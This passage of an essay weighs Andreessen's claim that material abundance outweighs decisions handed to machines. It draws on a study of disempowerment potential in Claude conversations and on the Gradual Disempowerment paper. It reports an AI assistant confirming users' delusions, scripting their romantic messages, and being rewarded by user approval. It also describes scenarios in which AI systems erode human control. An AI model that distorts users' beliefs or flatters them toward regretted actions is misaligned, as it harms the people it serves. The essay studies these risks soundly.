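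| The provider can change the terms at will, and leaving is costly | Gain, while the terms stay good | Loss | Uncertain |
| The decisions include medical treatment and voting, but the household can still override them | Gain on a simple count | Depends on how many voters use the same provider | Loss, if members stop judging for themselves |

In the first arrangement the household keeps all its old options and gains time and money, so Andreessen's conclusion is correct. But abundance hasn't made up for lost choices, because the household lost none. Only someone who thinks freedom consists in actually making decisions would object.

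The second case is the real test of whether abundance "more than offsets" the lost choices. Suppose the provider never raises its fee or steers the household toward products that pay it a commission. Someone who measures freedom by counting options will see a clear gain, perhaps slightly reduced to account for risk. Pettit would see a household that depends on the provider's permission, and he would take this more seriously for paying bills than for planning dinner. The arrangement may also limit the household's autonomy, since its members did not choose any terms the provider sets later, even if they chose the original ones carefully.

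Andreessen writes that the motto of every monopoly, a seller that customers can't leave, is "We don't care, because we don't have to." If competition works as he expects, those customers would be able to leave. His claim about freedom therefore depends on households being able to switch, however rich the software makes them.

In the third arrangement, a simple count of options gives five cancer treatments the same weight as five pasta sauces, which is a good reason to weight options as Sen does. On Dworkin's account, which is more permissive about medicine than Krook's, a patient who trusts a program and has thought about why can let it choose her treatment without giving up her autonomy. Voting is harder to hand over, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own judgment. People have long followed the recommendations of a party or a union, but they usually know what it stands for.

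Delegated votes also affect people outside the household. If two million households let the same program choose their candidates, its owner controls a large bloc of votes unless those households override its choices. The resulting government rules everyone, including people who never used the program and gained no free time from it.

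## What changes when the machines are AI systems?

Andreessen doesn't mention AI in the passage, but he published an essay about it four months before the manifesto. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because software didn't evolve to fight for survival. He writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

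Andreessen nevertheless expects every child to have an AI tutor and every adult an AI adviser, coach and therapist, "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". Chief executives, officials and generals will have AI advisers too. He thinks better decisions by leaders may be the most important benefit, because they affect so many people. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs accuses Andreessen of a bait and switch, in which he treats AI as mere code when discussing its dangers but gives it human virtues when discussing its benefits. Jacobs is right about the wording, though a program can give patient answers without feeling patient.

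*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the investment firm Point Nine's blog, objects that the sentence about goals contains many questionable assumptions. One of them is that only living things can have goals. A chess program isn't alive and wants nothing, but it chooses moves that lead toward checkmate, and its opponent has to plan for that. If a manager tells an AI system to cut a company's costs, the system will likewise look for ways to cut them, perhaps including some the manager never considered.

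Andreessen's argument in the passage doesn't depend on who wins this dispute, because he is writing about human autonomy, a person's capacity to direct her own life by her own values. An AI system's autonomy is its ability to act without supervision. Drivers let navigation programs choose their routes even though those programs have very little of this kind of autonomy.

The two kinds of autonomy become connected when AI systems act for people instead of advising them. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. An AI adviser shows her five and she picks one. An AI agent, which carries out a whole task by itself, rejects 200 flats, writes to landlords and bargains over the deposit, all on one instruction. She can overrule any decision she knows about, but checking them all would use up the time she hoped to save by letting the agent work unsupervised.

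Andreessen answers, as he did in the manifesto, that AI augments people. According to a16z, he still believed in June 2026 that it would expand human capability rather than replace it. Someone who uses AI this way still makes the decision, and knows more when she makes it. Whether people use it this way is an empirical question.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Some of the best evidence comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper was on the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

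The researchers studied situational disempowerment, in which a person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't her own, or acts in ways that don't fit her values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into a judgment she doesn't really hold, that economic needs matter more than nature. Or she might let it write her public comment because she is short of time, and the comment might not express her view. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS is as empowered as before.

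Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. For actions, this meant how far the user had handed value-laden decisions to the AI, which is close to what Andreessen concedes. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are also so rare that misrating a few moderate ones as severe could change the severe rate considerably.

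In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the AI may distort | A severe case | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

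The figures for actions are the most relevant to the passage. Severe cases are rarer for actions than for beliefs or values, but moderate cases are more common. People who let Claude make important decisions mostly hand over isolated decisions rather than control of their lives.

The potential for disempowerment varied widely by topic. The researchers found very little in software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). Some users asked Claude for romantic messages across 50 or more exchanges, and it told them exactly what to write, which emojis to use and when to send the messages.

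Some users regretted what they had done. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of all conversations that someone had acted against their own values, including remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs. The ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users chose to send as feedback, which may not be typical. In that set, conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers can't identify.

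The ratings are a problem for Andreessen's argument, which relies on "market discipline" to make sellers change or leave the market. Buyers can't punish a seller for harm they haven't noticed, and a company that trains its AI on users' approval in the moment may get more of the behaviour that people later regret.

Other findings support him. Anthropic reports that these users asked "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer, rather than being passively manipulated. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harm in itself, and they acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. Severe cases are also rare, though Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

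These findings don't show whether people gain more than they lose. The conversations come from one company's product, and the researchers mostly measured potential harm, not proven harm. They rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't track whether a person gradually handed over more decisions. They didn't measure the time or money that users saved, which Andreessen would count as gains. They also couldn't include people who never use a chatbot but whose bank or employer uses AI to make decisions about them.

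### Wages, prices and comparative advantage

The gains depend on premise 2, that machines create abundance and that it reaches people. Andreessen defends it with the standard argument that productivity growth lowers prices and raises wages, since workers' pay in a market depends on what an extra hour of their work produces. He adds Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create.

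He also relies on David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage, which he thinks "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 contracts or plan 20 menus, while a person can write one contract or plan one menu. The AI gives up five contracts for each menu it plans, while the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the person plans menus and the AI writes contracts, even though the AI is faster at both.

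The example shows that a person can still do useful work, but not that the work pays enough to live on. If computing is scarce, a menu can be worth up to five contracts. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for a dollar an hour, 20 menus cost a dollar, and nobody will pay a person more than five cents for one, so the planner would earn at most five cents an hour.

Andreessen has a reply to this. In a post on X, which Futurism reported in January 2025, he wrote that if AI makes wages crash, then prices must "crash to near zero" and people will get everything they need "for pennies". The quoted words are conditional, although Futurism presented them as a claim that AI must crash wages before utopia can arrive. The reply works for goods that machines can make, because five cents an hour is a decent wage if dinner costs a tenth of a cent.

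The abundance argument works less well for things that machines can't make more of, such as land. A household that earns $4,000 a month might pay $1,500 in rent and spend the rest on other things. If its income falls by 90% and everything except rent becomes 99% cheaper, the household has $400 a month. Its other purchases now cost only $25, but it can't pay the rent. Rents would probably fall too if most tenants were this poor, unless someone richer wanted the land.

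In 2026 Andreessen has been more reassuring about work. In a January interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen*, he called the panic about jobs "totally off base" and argued that AI is arriving at the perfect moment to counter shrinking populations and weak productivity growth. In May his partner David George called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). Andreessen also believes that the cost of intelligence is collapsing, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*. Cheap intelligence can raise wages as long as it makes human work more valuable. But once AI can do a job alone, a person can't earn more for that job than the AI costs.

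### If nobody needs people as workers

Andreessen treats the lost choices as a drawback and the abundance as a separate benefit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the two are connected. (Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the study of Claude.) Economies and states serve people fairly well at present, it says, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. A customer who buys coffee has the money to do so mainly because someone needs her work.

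If AI does that work instead, people lose both kinds of influence. Strikes achieve little when the employer can use AI, and so do boycotts by people who have hardly any money. Competition keeps this going even if managers have doubts, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that let AI decide faster. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Where markets already reward something bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, AI can supply it more effectively. People might look to the law for protection, but the companies that profit can spend their new wealth on influencing it.

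Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, through capital ownership or redistribution, but have less and less say in what the economy does. Andreessen accepts nearly this exchange in the passage, but Buterin would refuse it because he wants people to keep a share in steering the world. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though total output keeps growing and entertainment might still be abundant.

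Absolute disempowerment would undermine Andreessen's argument on his own terms, whatever one thinks freedom is. People now get their share of the output through their jobs, votes and spending. If they lose these to machines, they can also lose the abundance that was supposed to outweigh their lost choices.

The 300 years of rising wages he cites don't rule this out. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow while AI takes over some tasks and then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers in the early period would see the same rising wages that Andreessen points to. Past growth is therefore weak evidence against a collapse, though the model doesn't show that one will happen. Nordhaus's estimate has a similar weakness, because it describes an economy in which most households had wages to spend.

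*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But if wages fell sharply, companies would lose customers and governments would face angry voters, and either pressure could slow AI down while people still had enough power to act. Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that companies would meanwhile be using their growing wealth to shape public opinion. Whether people would act soon enough is hard to predict.

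Another reason for doubt is that pensioners in rich countries receive a good deal of the output without working, because they have savings and legal rights and can vote. But today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one themselves, and the state needs those workers. No one knows how well property and votes would protect people if the state needed nobody's labour, since there has never been such a state.

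Even if those protections hold, people without wages will need another source of income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the scenario from capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive, and recommends managing much of the risk late in that sequence, partly by ensuring people can meet their needs. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would leave people "farmed by the state". Kulveit and colleagues similarly compare people who have lost all economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm. Andreessen's alternative is work, which people would lack in this scenario. If wages crashed as in his 2025 post, he would have to drop his objection or explain how people with no pay and no capital would get even the pennies. Giving everyone a share in the companies that own the AI might suit his principles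 better, but he doesn't propose it in the manifesto.

Vinod Khosla, another well-known technology investor, agreed with Musk that money won't matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no one surrenders control to AI systems at any single moment. An AI company could therefore keep a promise never to surrender human control to its systems while its customers went on handing over one decision after another.
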